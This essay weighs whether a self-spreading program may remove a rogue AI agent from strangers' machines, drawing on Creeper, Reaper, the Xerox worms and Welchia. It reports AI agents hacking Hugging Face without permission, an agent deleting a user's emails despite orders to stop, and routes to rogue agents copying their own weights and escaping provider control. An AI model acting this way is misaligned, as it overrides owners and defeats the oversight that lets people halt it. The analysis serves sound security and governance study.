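# Reaper-style counter-agents: should a program sent to remove a rogue AI agent be allowed to spread?

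## What a counter-agent is and what it means for one to spread

A counter-agent is a program that someone sends to find and remove another program from networked machines. In the early 1970s, a program called Reaper travelled through ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, to find copies of a program called Creeper and log them out, as Shoch and Hupp (1982) recount in *The "Worm" Programs*. Today the target may be an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision.

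Suppose such an agent is running on four hundred machines. Some belong to a university, some to a hosting company, and some to small businesses whose staff don't know it is there. None of the owners let it in. A security team has written a program that can remove the agent, and proposes to release it on one affected machine and let it spread to the others by itself. The team owns none of the machines. It could write to every owner and wait, but some owners will not reply, and the agent may reach new machines in the meantime. Should the team be allowed to release the program?

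The numbers are invented, but agents have already got into systems without permission. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the case in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Worms, agents and rogue agents

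*The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford's report on a program that reached thousands of machines in November 1988, defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Some people at the time wanted to keep the word "worm" for harmless programs, because the first programs called worms did useful work in a research laboratory. Spafford argued that the name should depend on how a program spreads, because intent and effect are hard to judge.

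That choice matters for a counter-worm (also called a white worm or an anti-worm), which is a worm that someone releases to remove another worm or to close the flaw that the other worm uses. Under Spafford's definition, its author's good intentions don't affect whether it counts as a worm. A counter-agent is a worm only if it passes on copies of itself. It may be a short script with no AI, or it may be an AI agent.

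There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four properties drawn from earlier work to decide which products to cover. An agent operates with little human oversight. It pursues high-level goals by breaking them into steps, for which the Index required at least three uses of software tools in a row without human direction. It changes things outside the conversation, so it needs write access to a computer, which rules out a chatbot that only answers questions. It can also handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks.

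A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts on machines or accounts without permission from anyone entitled to give it. Some people dispute the word "rogue" because it suggests a motive. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert objects that capability is different from intent, and that poor containment isn't evidence that an AI independently chose to escape. Fortune (2026) reported a similar objection about a case at Anthropic, that the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. Both objections may well be right, but they don't affect a definition based on permission, because a machine's owner has the same interest in removing an agent whether it pursued its own goal or followed a badly written instruction.

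Other writers use the word more broadly. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, applies it to an agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. She had given it access to her mailbox, so it falls outside the narrower definition unless her order to stop withdrew that permission. Either way, the account was hers, so she could shut the agent out without anyone else's agreement. The difficulty with counter-agents begins when the rogue agent is on someone else's machine.

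### Moving, copying and sending a command

A program propagates, or spreads, when it goes from machine to machine under its own direction. It can move, leaving the old machine when it reaches the new one, or copy itself and run on both. The original Creeper moved and used one machine at a time, but Shoch and Hupp note that a later version sometimes also copied itself. Programs that move still exist. *Wactorz* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents on networked devices, in which an agent can migrate to another device with its code, software packages and model.

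A program that copies itself can clear a network much faster than one that only moves between machines. Suppose the security team's program needs ten minutes to clear a machine and reach the next. A single moving program would take almost three days to work through four hundred machines, and the rogue agent could return to a machine as soon as the program had left. If each copy instead made another every ten minutes, there would be two copies after ten minutes, four after twenty and 512 after ninety, enough in the ideal case to cover all four hundred machines.

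A program that spreads by copying itself carries any fault to every machine it reaches, so its faults multiply as fast as its copies. Halting it requires either finding every copy or sending a stop signal, a message that makes all running copies halt. The stop signal has to be designed in before release, and it works only on copies it can reach. A program that moves instead of copying itself runs on one machine at a time, so a fault is active only there, and anyone who wants to halt the program has only one instance to find.

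A removal command differs from both. An administrator who tells every computer on a company network to delete a certain program may act on thousands of machines within a minute. But nothing spreads, because the administrator's system determines where the command goes, and no machine that receives it passes it on. The command therefore works only on machines that the sender can address and that will carry it out.

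Where no such channel exists, people can publish a remedy and leave each site to apply it, as they did with the 1988 worm. Spafford reports that less than twelve hours after the worm was discovered, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt its spread, which were published on mailing lists and network news. Software patches followed the same day. But some sites had disconnected from the internet to quarantine themselves, which delayed the instructions. A program that travelled by network would have had the same trouble reaching those sites.

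### Three sources of permission

The most familiar permission is per-machine consent, in which the owner or operator of a machine allows a particular program to act on it. For example, someone with a slow laptop might let a technician run a removal tool. This permission covers only that tool on that laptop. On rented machines, it can be unclear whose consent counts, because the hosting company can switch the machine off but the customer controls what runs on it.

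Standing consent is permission that an owner gives in advance by installing a service that accepts visiting programs or updates. Anyone who turns on automatic updates on a phone agrees to run software that its maker has not yet written. Such consent can have limits. The worms that Shoch and Hupp built at Xerox in California ran on colleagues' computers at night. The two researchers could assure them that no worm program contained the software needed to write to a disk, so people who left a disk in the drive were accepting a program that could not alter it. Someone who consents to a word processor's updates has hardly consented to a program that searches the whole machine for a rogue agent.

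The third source is court authority, where a judge's permission to act on a machine replaces its owner's. Just as a search warrant lets police open a garage while the owner is away, a judge can let them delete a program from computers whose owners have never heard of the case. The owners have not agreed, but someone outside the police has reviewed the reasons and can set limits.

### Two questions in one

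The security team wants to run its program on machines whose owners have not agreed, and to let the program choose the next machine. Either request can be granted without the other.

The Xerox worms selected their own machines, but a machine had to accept the worm before it could run there. A part of the worm running on one computer started from that computer's network number and worked upwards without a supplied list, querying each machine in turn to find out whether it was idle. If a machine replied that it was, the worm requested a restart over the network, which the machine had to accept. Shoch and Hupp stress that the design offered no way to seize control of a machine from outside.

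A police removal under a warrant can reverse this arrangement. A judge approves action on machines whose owners have not agreed, and the police send a removal command only to those machines, so people have chosen every destination in advance.

The owner of a machine agrees to an ordinary software update, and the vendor's servers control where it goes. The 1988 worm broke in through flaws in standard software and found further targets by reading the network information stored on each machine it had entered. A counter-worm on the open internet would also spread without the owners' consent or central control, though for a better purpose.

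Whether a counter-agent directs its own spread is a separate question from whether it has consent, but self-directed spread makes consent harder to establish. Someone working from a list can check that they have permission for each machine before sending anything, while a program that selects its own targets has to find out from the machine itself whether it may enter. This was possible at Xerox because users had left a program running on their computers that replied to such inquiries. Most machines on the internet have nothing comparable, and a flaw that lets a program in does not amount to permission. Court approval raises a related problem, because a judge would be approving a rule for choosing machines without knowing which ones it would pick.

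### Where the agent's model runs

Whether anyone needs a counter-agent depends largely on how the rogue agent is built. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model connected to an execution loop and a set of tools. The loop is ordinary software that sends text to the model and acts on the output. It may run on any of the four hundred machines while the model runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which records every request against an account.

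In that arrangement the provider can stop the agent without touching any of the four hundred machines. Once it knows which account is responsible, it can "warn, throttle, suspend, or terminate" the deployment, as Chocron and colleagues put it. If it suspends the account, the agent stops because its loops have no model to call. The owners still have to clean up their machines, since the agent's files remain and any ordinary programs it installed keep running. Dependence on a hosted model is common. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the thirty agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families of models. The index covers popular commercial products as of the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence about agents that criminals build, though Chocron and colleagues point out that malicious operators also use hosted models because they are convenient and capable.

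The provider's power is limited in two ways. First, it must identify the account, but the victim who sees the agent's actions can't see which account is behind them, and the provider can't see those actions. Chocron and colleagues write that in the Hugging Face case, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected. Second, an agent may be able to change providers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists the routes by which an agent can reach a model, including the developers' own services, cloud platforms that resell them, intermediaries that offer hundreds of models through one connection, and companies that host models with public weights. Most agents let the user switch routes by changing a single setting. If a rogue agent has working accounts with three companies, all three have to act.

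None of this helps if the agent has its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It can then run the model on a machine it occupies, so a provider has no traffic to notice and no account to close. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing method. Owners can still switch off their own machines, but no single party can switch off the agent.

Copying a model's weights is not difficult. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Most office computers could store a large model's weights but could not run it at a useful speed. A rogue agent might therefore keep its model on a few well-equipped machines and only its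 loops on the rest. Shutting down those few machines would then disable the others, much as a model provider could by cutting off access.

An agent can come to hold its own weights in two ways. Its operator can build it on a model with public weights, which anyone with the hardware can already do, or a private model's weights can leave the company that trained it. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes the break-ins and break-outs that have happened from "full escape", which Sourbut still considered hypothetical in October 2026, though perhaps near.

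The case for a counter-agent that spreads is strongest against an agent that has copied its own weights to the machines of many owners, since there is no provider to call and asking every owner takes time. Success would also be hardest to confirm against such an agent. Barnett argues that once a model exists, it may be infeasible to verify that every copy has been deleted, even if they all have been. He was writing about governments trying to reassure one another, but a counter-agent's sender would face the same problem. Even if the counter-agent cleared every machine it reached, the sender would not know whether a copy remained on a disconnected drive.

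## Creeper, Reaper and the Xerox worms: what the records say

Reaper is the usual precedent for sending one program across a network to remove another, but there is little evidence about it, and most of that comes from two recollections. Shoch and Hupp described Creeper and Reaper in a few sentences in 1982, with help from friends who had worked on ARPANET, and warned that their summary was probably neither complete nor fully accurate. Ray Tomlinson, the engineer best known for inventing email, answered a blogger's questions about both programs in 2014, some forty years after the events. OSnews reprinted the interview in 2016, shortly after his death.

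*Natural Communication with Computers* (Sutherland and Thomas, 1974) was written much closer to the events. It is the final report that Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the Massachusetts research firm where Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, sent in December 1974 to ARPA, the US defence agency that had paid for the work. The report describes Creeper briefly and doesn't mention Reaper, so accounts of what Reaper did depend on memory, mostly Tomlinson's.

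### A program that could change computers

Tomlinson said that Thomas was working on a contract to let programs move to another computer and run there. When the east coast computers were busy, it was still early morning in the west, so a program might do better by moving there. It might also move to the computer that held the data it needed, instead of having all the data sent to it. Creeper, which in Tomlinson's words "moved because it could", had no purpose beyond demonstrating that such a move was possible.

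Shoch and Hupp describe how Creeper moved between computers running TENEX, an operating system that BBN had developed. It would start printing a file, then stop, find another TENEX computer and open a connection to it. It then transferred itself, along with its files and the rest of its working state, and started running on the new machine. Sutherland and Thomas report that the move did not interfere with the task under way. BBN later used the same technique in an air traffic simulation that ran on several computers, so that parts of it could move to other computers while the simulation continued.

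Tomlinson then altered Creeper so that it sometimes copied itself instead of just moving. By 2014 he could not recall exactly why, but he thought he had imagined a program that was analysing some data and found signs of more data elsewhere. It would send a second instance of itself to analyse that data while the original carried on. Each instance would end when its analysis was done, so nobody would need to collect them.

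### How Reaper knew when to stop

That plan depended on the software working properly. Tomlinson pointed out that such a program might fail to detect that it had already visited a set of data, and would then keep copying itself and jumping from site to site forever. He said this possibility led to Reaper. Later in the same interview, he said his motive was purely the satisfaction of having done it. The two answers are consistent if Reaper was an exercise prompted by a possible fault. Neither suggests that he wrote it because Creeper was out of control.

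Tomlinson said Reaper "had the problem of knowing when its job was finished", but that a simple program could keep track of the computers it had visited. Only "28 or so" computers ran TENEX, so the program could easily visit them all unless the network became disconnected.

Even 28 may be too high. Sutherland and Thomas counted four TENEX computers on the network when their project began in July 1971. In *A Resource Sharing Executive for the ARPANET* (1973), Thomas counted nine in January 1973, out of 45 computers of all kinds. If Creeper and Reaper ran in 1971 or 1972, as most accounts say, Reaper probably had fewer than ten machines to search, and Tomlinson was probably remembering a later figure. The lower number would strengthen his point that the search was easy.

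Reaper could search every machine on its list and still miss Creeper, because Creeper could move too. For example, a copy of Creeper could jump from the twentieth machine to the fifth after Reaper had searched the fifth and gone on to the sixth. With so few machines, it would have been easy to search them all again or to telephone the operators and ask. But a team chasing an agent across four hundred machines, and unsure whether there are more, has no complete list to work through.

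Tomlinson also had an advantage that few senders of a counter-agent will have. He had written the version of Creeper that Reaper was looking for, so he knew exactly what it looked like when it ran. Nothing in either recollection suggests that Creeper tried to hide or resist removal. Neither recollection includes any results, such as how many copies Reaper found or whether it missed any. Tomlinson had kept no code from either program.

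### What the sites had agreed to

Tomlinson said that Creeper and Reaper both travelled through RSEXEC, the Resource Sharing Executive, a service that BBN had developed for TENEX computers. A program could use RSEXEC to package itself with its data and send itself to another computer, where RSEXEC unpacked and started it. Creeper and Reaper "were not subverting some other mechanism to achieve their ends", he said. BBN had needed the operators' permission to install RSEXEC, and Tomlinson called those operators collaborators in the effort. In many retellings, however, Creeper breaks into computers and Reaper breaks in after it. Securelist, a website run by the security company Kaspersky, describes Creeper as a virus that someone "detected" on ARPANET and that could gain access to remote systems by itself through a modem.

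If he was right, Reaper had standing consent, and it came in by the same route and under the same permission as Creeper. Welchia, a counter-worm that someone released on the internet in 2003, had no such consent.

Documents from the time support part of this. Thomas wrote in 1973 that BBN had distributed a first release of RSEXEC to the TENEX sites. Each site's computer ran its own service program, which would deal with any remote program that followed the agreed protocol. The system needed only an ordinary user's access to the machines. Thomas described using it to handle files on several computers as if they were on one, find out where another user was logged in, and link two users' terminals so that they could converse. But he did not describe sending a running program from one computer to another. Sutherland and Thomas also treat Creeper and RSEXEC as separate work.

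So Tomlinson's statement that the two programs travelled through RSEXEC has no direct support from the 1970s. Perhaps an experimental version had this ability, or perhaps he called an earlier mechanism by the name of BBN's next system. I wouldn't put much weight on the name, and the case for consent doesn't depend on it. BBN wrote and maintained the operating system on every machine that Creeper could visit, and Thomas noted that ARPA owned all the TENEX computers except BBN's own two. ARPA was paying for the experiment and BBN was running it, so the owners of all the machines were involved. The security team with four hundred machines to clear has no comparable owner to ask for permission.

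It is less clear how far the permission went. The operators had agreed to a service that accepted visiting programs, and they knew about the Creeper demonstration, but Tomlinson did not say whether anyone told them about Reaper. Letting a visiting program run on a computer is a smaller permission than letting it shut down other programs there. The difference hardly mattered when the only program at risk was Creeper, which nobody needed, but it would matter a good deal if the visitor could mistake an owner's program for its target.

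Sutherland and Thomas of BBN wrote that the experience with Creeper emphasised the need for a form of login designed for programs, and for new ways to authenticate them. Elsewhere in the report, they explained that when a program acting for a user asks one computer for access, and another computer vouches for the user's identity, the first has to decide whether to trust the second. Passwords did not solve this, because using the same password everywhere would expose every site if one was insecure, and separate passwords had to be stored somewhere the program could reach.

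They proposed setting up a few secure sites whose only role was to vouch for users. When a program wanted access to a computer, a trusted process at one of these sites would confirm whom the program was acting for, and the computer would grant or refuse access on that basis. They had not worked out how to handle a program that kept running after its user had left. A counter-agent released to travel on its own would be in that position, and the owner of a machine it reached would want to know who had sent it.

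The interviewer finally asked Tomlinson whether something like Reaper could find and remove today's viruses. Tomlinson replied that he had not considered the idea before and, after about 45 seconds' thought, did not think it practical. He gave no reasons. This is weak evidence because it was an offhand answer about viruses in general, but it means nobody can cite Tomlinson, who wrote Reaper, in favour of repeating the experiment.

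### Where the accounts disagree

The year 1972, which popular accounts often give for Reaper, is plausible but does not come from a witness. Neither Tomlinson nor Shoch and Hupp dated the program, although Shoch and Hupp placed much of the ARPANET work they described in the early 1970s. Guinness World Records' *First computer worm* dates Creeper to 17 March 1971. That is hard to reconcile with BBN's final report, which includes Creeper in work from July 1971 onwards. Guinness also calls Thomas's program self-replicating, whereas Shoch and Hupp credit the copying to Tomlinson's later version.

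Accounts also differ on who wrote Reaper. Securelist calls its creation anonymous and adds that even the participants could not say whether the same people had written both programs. Shoch and Hupp don't name an author. But when the interviewer told Tomlinson that he alone had created Reaper, Tomlinson did not correct the claim and explained his motive. He was in a position to know, and no one else appears to have claimed to have written it.

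Reaper's value as a precedent depends on whether it copied itself. Securelist describes it as a virus that spread to networked machines. Shoch and Hupp, who distinguished the Creeper that moved from the one that copied itself, wrote only that Reaper "moved through the net". Tomlinson described a program that kept track of the computers it was visiting, which also suggests a single program moving between machines. Copies could have shared a list, but he didn't mention that. Reaper probably moved without copying itself, so it is not a precedent for releasing a remover that multiplies.

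Tomlinson was definite that Creeper caused no unintended problems on any system. He said BBN ran it only a few times, mostly on its own machines for debugging, then a couple of times to check that it worked more widely and a couple of times for the demonstration. He was defending his own work from memory, but no one who was there has contradicted him. He rejected the word "infected" as inaccurate, and it comes from writers who described the program long afterwards.

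### How Reaper became a rescue story

The version with a runaway Creeper reached a large audience in May 1984, through A. K. Dewdney's column on recreational computing in *Scientific American*. Dewdney used the story to introduce Core War, a game in which two programs try to destroy each other inside a simulated computer memory. In the story as he had heard it, a mischievous programmer at a corporate laboratory wrote Creeper, which duplicated itself every time it ran and could spread through the company's network. Its copies were soon crowding out useful programs and data. Someone then wrote Reaper, which also duplicated itself. It destroyed copies of Creeper until it could find no more, and then destroyed itself.

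Dewdney admitted that the story had fairly obvious holes and that he had believed it perhaps because he wanted to. He tried to trace it and decided that it probably combined two real programs. One was Darwin, a Bell Laboratories game in which programs compete for space in a computer's memory. The other was the worm Shoch had built at Xerox. Dewdney seems not to have known that Shoch and Hupp had described the real Creeper and Reaper two years earlier.

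The story makes Reaper look like a better argument for counter-agents than the witnesses' accounts do, because it adds an emergency, a remedy that copies itself, and a clean ending. The ending is the least convincing part, since a program that quits when it can find no more targets may quit because none are left or because the rest are on machines it can't reach. With Tomlinson's list of visited machines, Reaper could at least track how much of the network it had covered.

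### The Xerox worm that would not stay small

One of Shoch and Hupp's programs did run out of control on a research network in those early years. Their laboratory, the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, had more than a hundred Alto computers on a local network, and many were idle at night. A worm there consisted of segments, each running on a different Alto, that exchanged status reports. If one segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead and found another idle machine to run a replacement, so a worm meant to have three segments would keep returning to three.

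One night the researchers left a small worm running, with no task except to test this mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted the memory test that idle Altos normally ran, it ran briefly before the worm took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed. The worm was then still short of a segment, so it searched for another machine. Shoch and Hupp suspected, but never confirmed, that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could no longer start a new segment.

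The rule meant to keep the worm at a fixed size had made it spread. Whenever a machine crashed, the surviving segments tried to replace the lost segment on another machine, which then crashed too. The researchers could not tell where in their large building the surviving segments were running, and some of the machines were in rooms that were locked that morning.

They had, however, prepared for something like this by building a stop signal into the worm, out of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". They sent the signal from a separate control program, and all worm activity stopped.

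The stop signal ended the spread but repaired nothing. About a hundred Altos were still down, and someone had to restart each one in person, because an Alto with no program running could not use the network. The signal also depended on the surviving segments being able to receive it and act on it. If the corruption had damaged that part of the program and left the copying intact, the researchers would have had to switch off the machines by hand.

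The users' two safeguards, the restart request that each machine had to accept and the promise to leave disks alone, both held. Shoch and Hupp found no case of a worm trying to write to a local disk. But a machine that accepted the request could not check whether the program it was about to receive was faulty, and a faulty program could crash the machine without touching its disk. The owners had consented with the danger to their disks in mind and had not foreseen these crashes.

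Shoch and Hupp then found other ways a worm could grow by mistake. In one, a cable fault splits the network while a worm has one segment on each side. Each segment treats the other as lost and starts a replacement, so when the connection returns there are two worms on four machines instead of one worm on two. In another, messages can travel from one machine to a second but not back. One segment then detects no problem while the other signals that a replacement is needed. The researchers made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that constantly had trouble receiving messages from the rest would treat itself as the cause and shut down.

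The researchers also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the local network. If a worm grew beyond set limits, the watcher could automatically restrict its size or shut it down. It also logged what each segment did, which helped them work out what had gone wrong. After this initial period, they report, the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

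The Xerox worms are better evidence than Reaper about what a spreading counter-agent might do, even though they weren't designed to remove another program. The researchers were experts working in their own building, on nearly identical machines, with colleagues who had agreed to take part. They still lost about a hundred machines to what they thought was one bad copy. The watcher worked because it could monitor an entire local network, which nobody can do for four hundred machines belonging to strangers.

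### Animal, and a remedy with an expiry date

The one early story in which a self-copying program did remove another comes from a reader's letter, reported in *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Dewdney's follow-up column of March 1985. David D. Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to Dewdney about Animal, a guessing game popular at an unnamed company. The player thought of an animal, and the program asked questions to work out which. When it guessed wrong, it asked the player for a question that would help it next time.

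A programmer wanted everyone to have the most recent version of a game. The company's computer had no shared directory, but it let programs write in other people's directories. So he made the game copy itself into another user's directory each time he played, overwriting any older version there. Eventually every directory had a copy, and employees who moved to other divisions took the game to new machines. The copies began to clog the disks.

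The cure was a new version that copied itself into two directories each time someone played it, to gradually replace all the old ones. After a year, a date built into the program made each copy play one last game, say goodbye to the user and delete itself.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could work and why it needed a long time. Suppose a share *x* of the directories holds the new version, people play every copy equally often, and each copy lands in a random directory. On average, each play converts 2*x*(1 − *x*) directories to the new version and *x*(1 − *x*) back to the old one, a net gain of *x*(1 − *x*). When half the directories have the new version, it gains one directory every four plays. When 99 per cent have it, it gains one about every hundred plays. The last old copies therefore take the longest to replace, and any that outlasted the expiry date could have begun to spread again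 with nothing to oppose them.

The fixed date avoided Reaper's problem of determining when the job was finished, because the program stopped then whether or not it had succeeded. But by Clark's description, a copy deleted itself only after someone had played it, so a copy that nobody opened again would have stayed where it was. Nobody seems to have asked the users, either, before putting the new version in their directories.

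Clark's letter is a recollection, and it gives no date or company to check it against. Securelist tells a story with a different ending about a similar game, Animal. In its account, the game ran on a Univac 1108 in 1975, and programmers tried to control it with a new version that looked for older ones and destroyed them, but this did not fully solve the problem. The two stories may concern separate incidents, or one of them may be wrong. Securelist's account of Creeper is a reason for caution about its account of Animal.

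Dewdney's column has another discouraging case, reported by the person responsible, Richard Skrenta, a high school student in Pittsburgh. Skrenta had written a virus that spread between Apple computers on floppy disks. It infected his own disks, his friends' disks and some of his mathematics teacher's. He then wrote a second program to wipe it out, but the remedy never worked as well as the original, even though he knew his virus as well as Tomlinson had known Creeper.

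According to Securelist, a new version of the operating system finally stopped the Univac game. It changed the file system so that the game could no longer multiply, and no second program was needed to find and remove the copies.

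## Counter-worms released on the internet

The best-documented counter-worm is Welchia, also called Nachi, released in August 2003. It targeted Blaster, a worm that had begun spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows a week earlier. Unlike Reaper, it entered computers at companies, universities and government offices without permission.

### What Welchia did

According to F-Secure, a security company, Welchia looked for Blaster on each computer it entered, stopped it if it was running and deleted its file. It then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch for the flaw. Naraine (2003) reported in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* that it also restarted the computer and searched for others to enter. It would stop working once the computer's clock reached 2004. The code contained a message, never shown on screen, in which the programmer declared love for a wife and baby, said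 the worm would remove itself in 2004, and apologised.

Welchia spread widely. Within days, the security company Symantec estimated that Blaster or Welchia had infected 700,000 machines, as ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reported. Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, noted that most of the infections counted as Blaster were really Welchia, so Welchia probably infected more machines than the worm it was meant to remove.

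It is much less certain how many computers Welchia protected. F-Secure warned that the patch did not always install, and the worm looked for it in only four language versions of Windows. Welchia also entered computers through the flaw whether or not they had Blaster, so many had nothing to remove. It did not eliminate Blaster, which was still spreading a year later.

### A network that Blaster had spared

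The Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which then served about 97,000 users, was one of the networks where Welchia had no Blaster infection to remove. The Navy had updated its antivirus software to recognise Blaster, and Blaster had not got in. Welchia got in on the afternoon of Monday 18 August. It brought web services on 50,000 PCs to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*.

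Some early reports described worse disruption. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, passed on a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and called the case "the final nail in the coffin" for such worms. According to IT World Canada, the Navy said that earlier statements that the network had gone offline were inaccurate. EDS, the contractor that ran the network, said that desktop computers still worked and that users had intermittent delays with outside email and some shared drives. EDS had reason to play down the damage, since it had recently called the network the most secure in government, but Navy officials agreed that they had never shut the network down.

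Recovery took most of the week. Three days after the worm arrived, it was still affecting about 5,000 computers, according to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI*. Some were at small, remote sites that could not download the fix, so the Navy had to send people there. By the next day about 95 per cent of the network was working.

Microsoft's patch had been available for a month, but the Navy was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. It planned to begin installing the patch that same week. Wherever Welchia installed the patch on a Navy machine, it overrode the Navy's decision to test first. A worm that restarts a stranger's computer also gives no warning. The Navy's own repair restarted people's computers too, but the help desk warned them first. Its recorded message, quoted in Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm*, told users that they might lose work in progress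 and should save more often.

The Navy's delay in sending out the patch left a gap that a hostile worm could have used just as Welchia did. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said it "would have been nice" to have sent the patch out two days earlier. Welchia's author could cite the delay as a defense. However, an earlier patch would have prevented only the harm Welchia did, because the antivirus software was already stopping Blaster. The delay is a reason for the Navy to test faster, but it hardly gives an outsider the right to decide when to install the patch, particularly one who could not know what it would do to the Navy's software.

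### Airports, state offices and visas

Welchia hit Air Canada the day after the Navy's trouble began. The airline had to check in passengers by hand across the country, according to the Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*. The worm also disrupted its call centres but not its flight operations systems, according to The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*. The airline was still recovering from a power blackout a few days earlier, which the worm's author could not have planned for.

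In Kentucky, the worm interfered with state computers that handled vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that it affected hundreds, if not thousands, of computers. A state official said that the worm did nothing really harmful to a PC itself, but that its search traffic could slow a workstation so much that it might as well have been off.

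Five weeks after its release, Welchia reached the US State Department. It disrupted the system that embassies used to check visa applicants against lists of names, including those of 78,000 suspected terrorists. Naraine (2003) reported in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* that the outage lasted a few hours and did not damage the system. The department had cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices during the cleanup, which may have caused some of the interruption. The disruption was minor, but it shows that a counter-worm can spread far beyond the machines its author had in mind.

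### Why the remedy disrupted more than the disease

Most of the trouble came from Welchia's search for addresses with working computers, which sent inquiries so fast that they flooded local networks. Weaver and Ellis (2006) write in *White worms don't work* that Blaster searched slowly and its traffic looked ordinary. Neel Mehta of Internet Security Systems told ITBusiness.ca that Welchia searched over 300 connections at once, compared with 20 for Blaster.

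Welchia's repairs added to the load on networks. Its copies did not coordinate their downloads, so many computers on the same network downloaded the patch at the same time. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explained that this could bring down the network in large companies. An administrator with a list of machines could have sent the patch to a few hundred at a time, or downloaded it once and shared it.

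Welchia could still infect some web servers whose owners had patched the flaw that Blaster used, because it also exploited a second flaw. Vincent Weafer of Symantec told Naraine that the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. They had to go from desktop to desktop to remove Welchia.

These were faults of one program, and a more careful author might have avoided them. David Perry of the security company Trend Micro told Time that "virus writers don't do quality assurance". Welchia is therefore good evidence that a counter-worm can do serious harm by accident. It is poor evidence of how a counter-worm would behave if experts had tested it, a court had authorised it and its senders could halt it with a stop signal. None of the counter-worms in this record had all three safeguards.

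Weaver and Ellis argue that it is hard to make a worm do exactly what its author wants, even after a lot of testing, and harder when another worm is already spreading and there is no time. A counter-worm that searched more slowly would cause less congestion but give its target a longer lead. In their simulation, even a counter-worm as fast as its target saved few machines.

They also argue that nobody with permission needs a counter-worm. An owner who agrees to outside help can install an update service, which reaches every machine that has it and no others. Someone without permission usually commits a crime just by entering. This argument is very strong for a company's own network. It is weaker for four hundred strangers' machines, since few of the owners will have installed such a service, but a worm would lack their permission too.

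### Good worm or jealous worm

Welchia's author may not have meant well. Weaver and Ellis write that the worm opened a backdoor, which lets someone take control of the machine later. In their view, the author had the worm remove Blaster because Blaster made computers unstable, and install the patch to keep rivals out. Attackers routinely close the flaw they used to get in, since a hijacked computer is worth more to them if they don't have to share it.

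Others had reached a similar view by February 2004, when a second version, Welchia.B, appeared. It removed the worm Mydoom.A, which was due to stop spreading on the day that Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reported Welchia.B. The article quotes three researchers, Peter Ferrie, Péter Ször and Frédéric Perriot, who preferred the name "jealous worm" to "good worm".

Some evidence suggests that Welchia's author meant well. F-Secure judged that the worm's effects on the infected computer itself appeared to be beneficial. Its expiry date also meant losing every infected machine after four and a half months, which is hard to explain if the author wanted to keep them. This evidence doesn't settle the question, and an administrator in August 2003 had even less of it. A friendly message in the code didn't prove good intent, because a hostile author could have written the same one. Anyone who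 found Welchia on a machine had to treat it as an intrusion and check what else it had done.

### What the expiry date achieved

The expiry date that Welchia's author had set in advance seems to have cleared more machines than administrators did. Brent Van Dussen, who had tracked the worm since August, estimated in a January 2004 message to a network operators' mailing list that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of the infected machines (*Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, 2004). After 1 January the rest apparently removed the worm when they restarted, and traffic returned to normal. This is one operator's estimate, and he could not say whether the remaining machines numbered thousands or millions. Even so, the expiry date is the clearest success in Welchia's record.

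Welchia would not remove itself until 2004, and Oliver Friederichs of Symantec asked in ITBusiness.ca what owners were supposed to do until then with the worm still running on their systems. F-Secure suggested setting the computer's clock forward to 2004 and restarting the machine, which removed the worm at once. Owners could stop Welchia this way, but only one machine at a time and only if they knew it was there.

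An expiry date also works only if the computer's clock is right. The first Code Red worm, in July 2001, was supposed to stop spreading on the 20th of the month. Paxson found that it survived on computers whose clocks were wrong, and one such machine was enough to restart it on 1 August. The third version of Welchia would end on 1 June 2004 or after running for 120 days, whichever came first, according to Symantec's description, *W32.Welchia.C.Worm*.

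An expiry date can also come too soon. A second worm, Code Red 2, removed the first Code Red from the machines it entered and was programmed to stop working on 1 October 2001. When it did, the first Code Red came back. Code Red 2 was a hostile program that installed a backdoor, not a counter-worm, but the same could happen when a counter-agent expires. A later date would reduce that risk but would leave a second intruder on the owners' machines for longer.

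### Cheese and Code Green

Two programs from 2001 show other ways to limit where a counter-worm goes. Cheese appeared that May to clean up after a worm called Lion, which had left backdoors on servers. The programmer explained in a code comment that they wrote Cheese "to try and do some good" (Lee, 2001, *Cheese Worm*).

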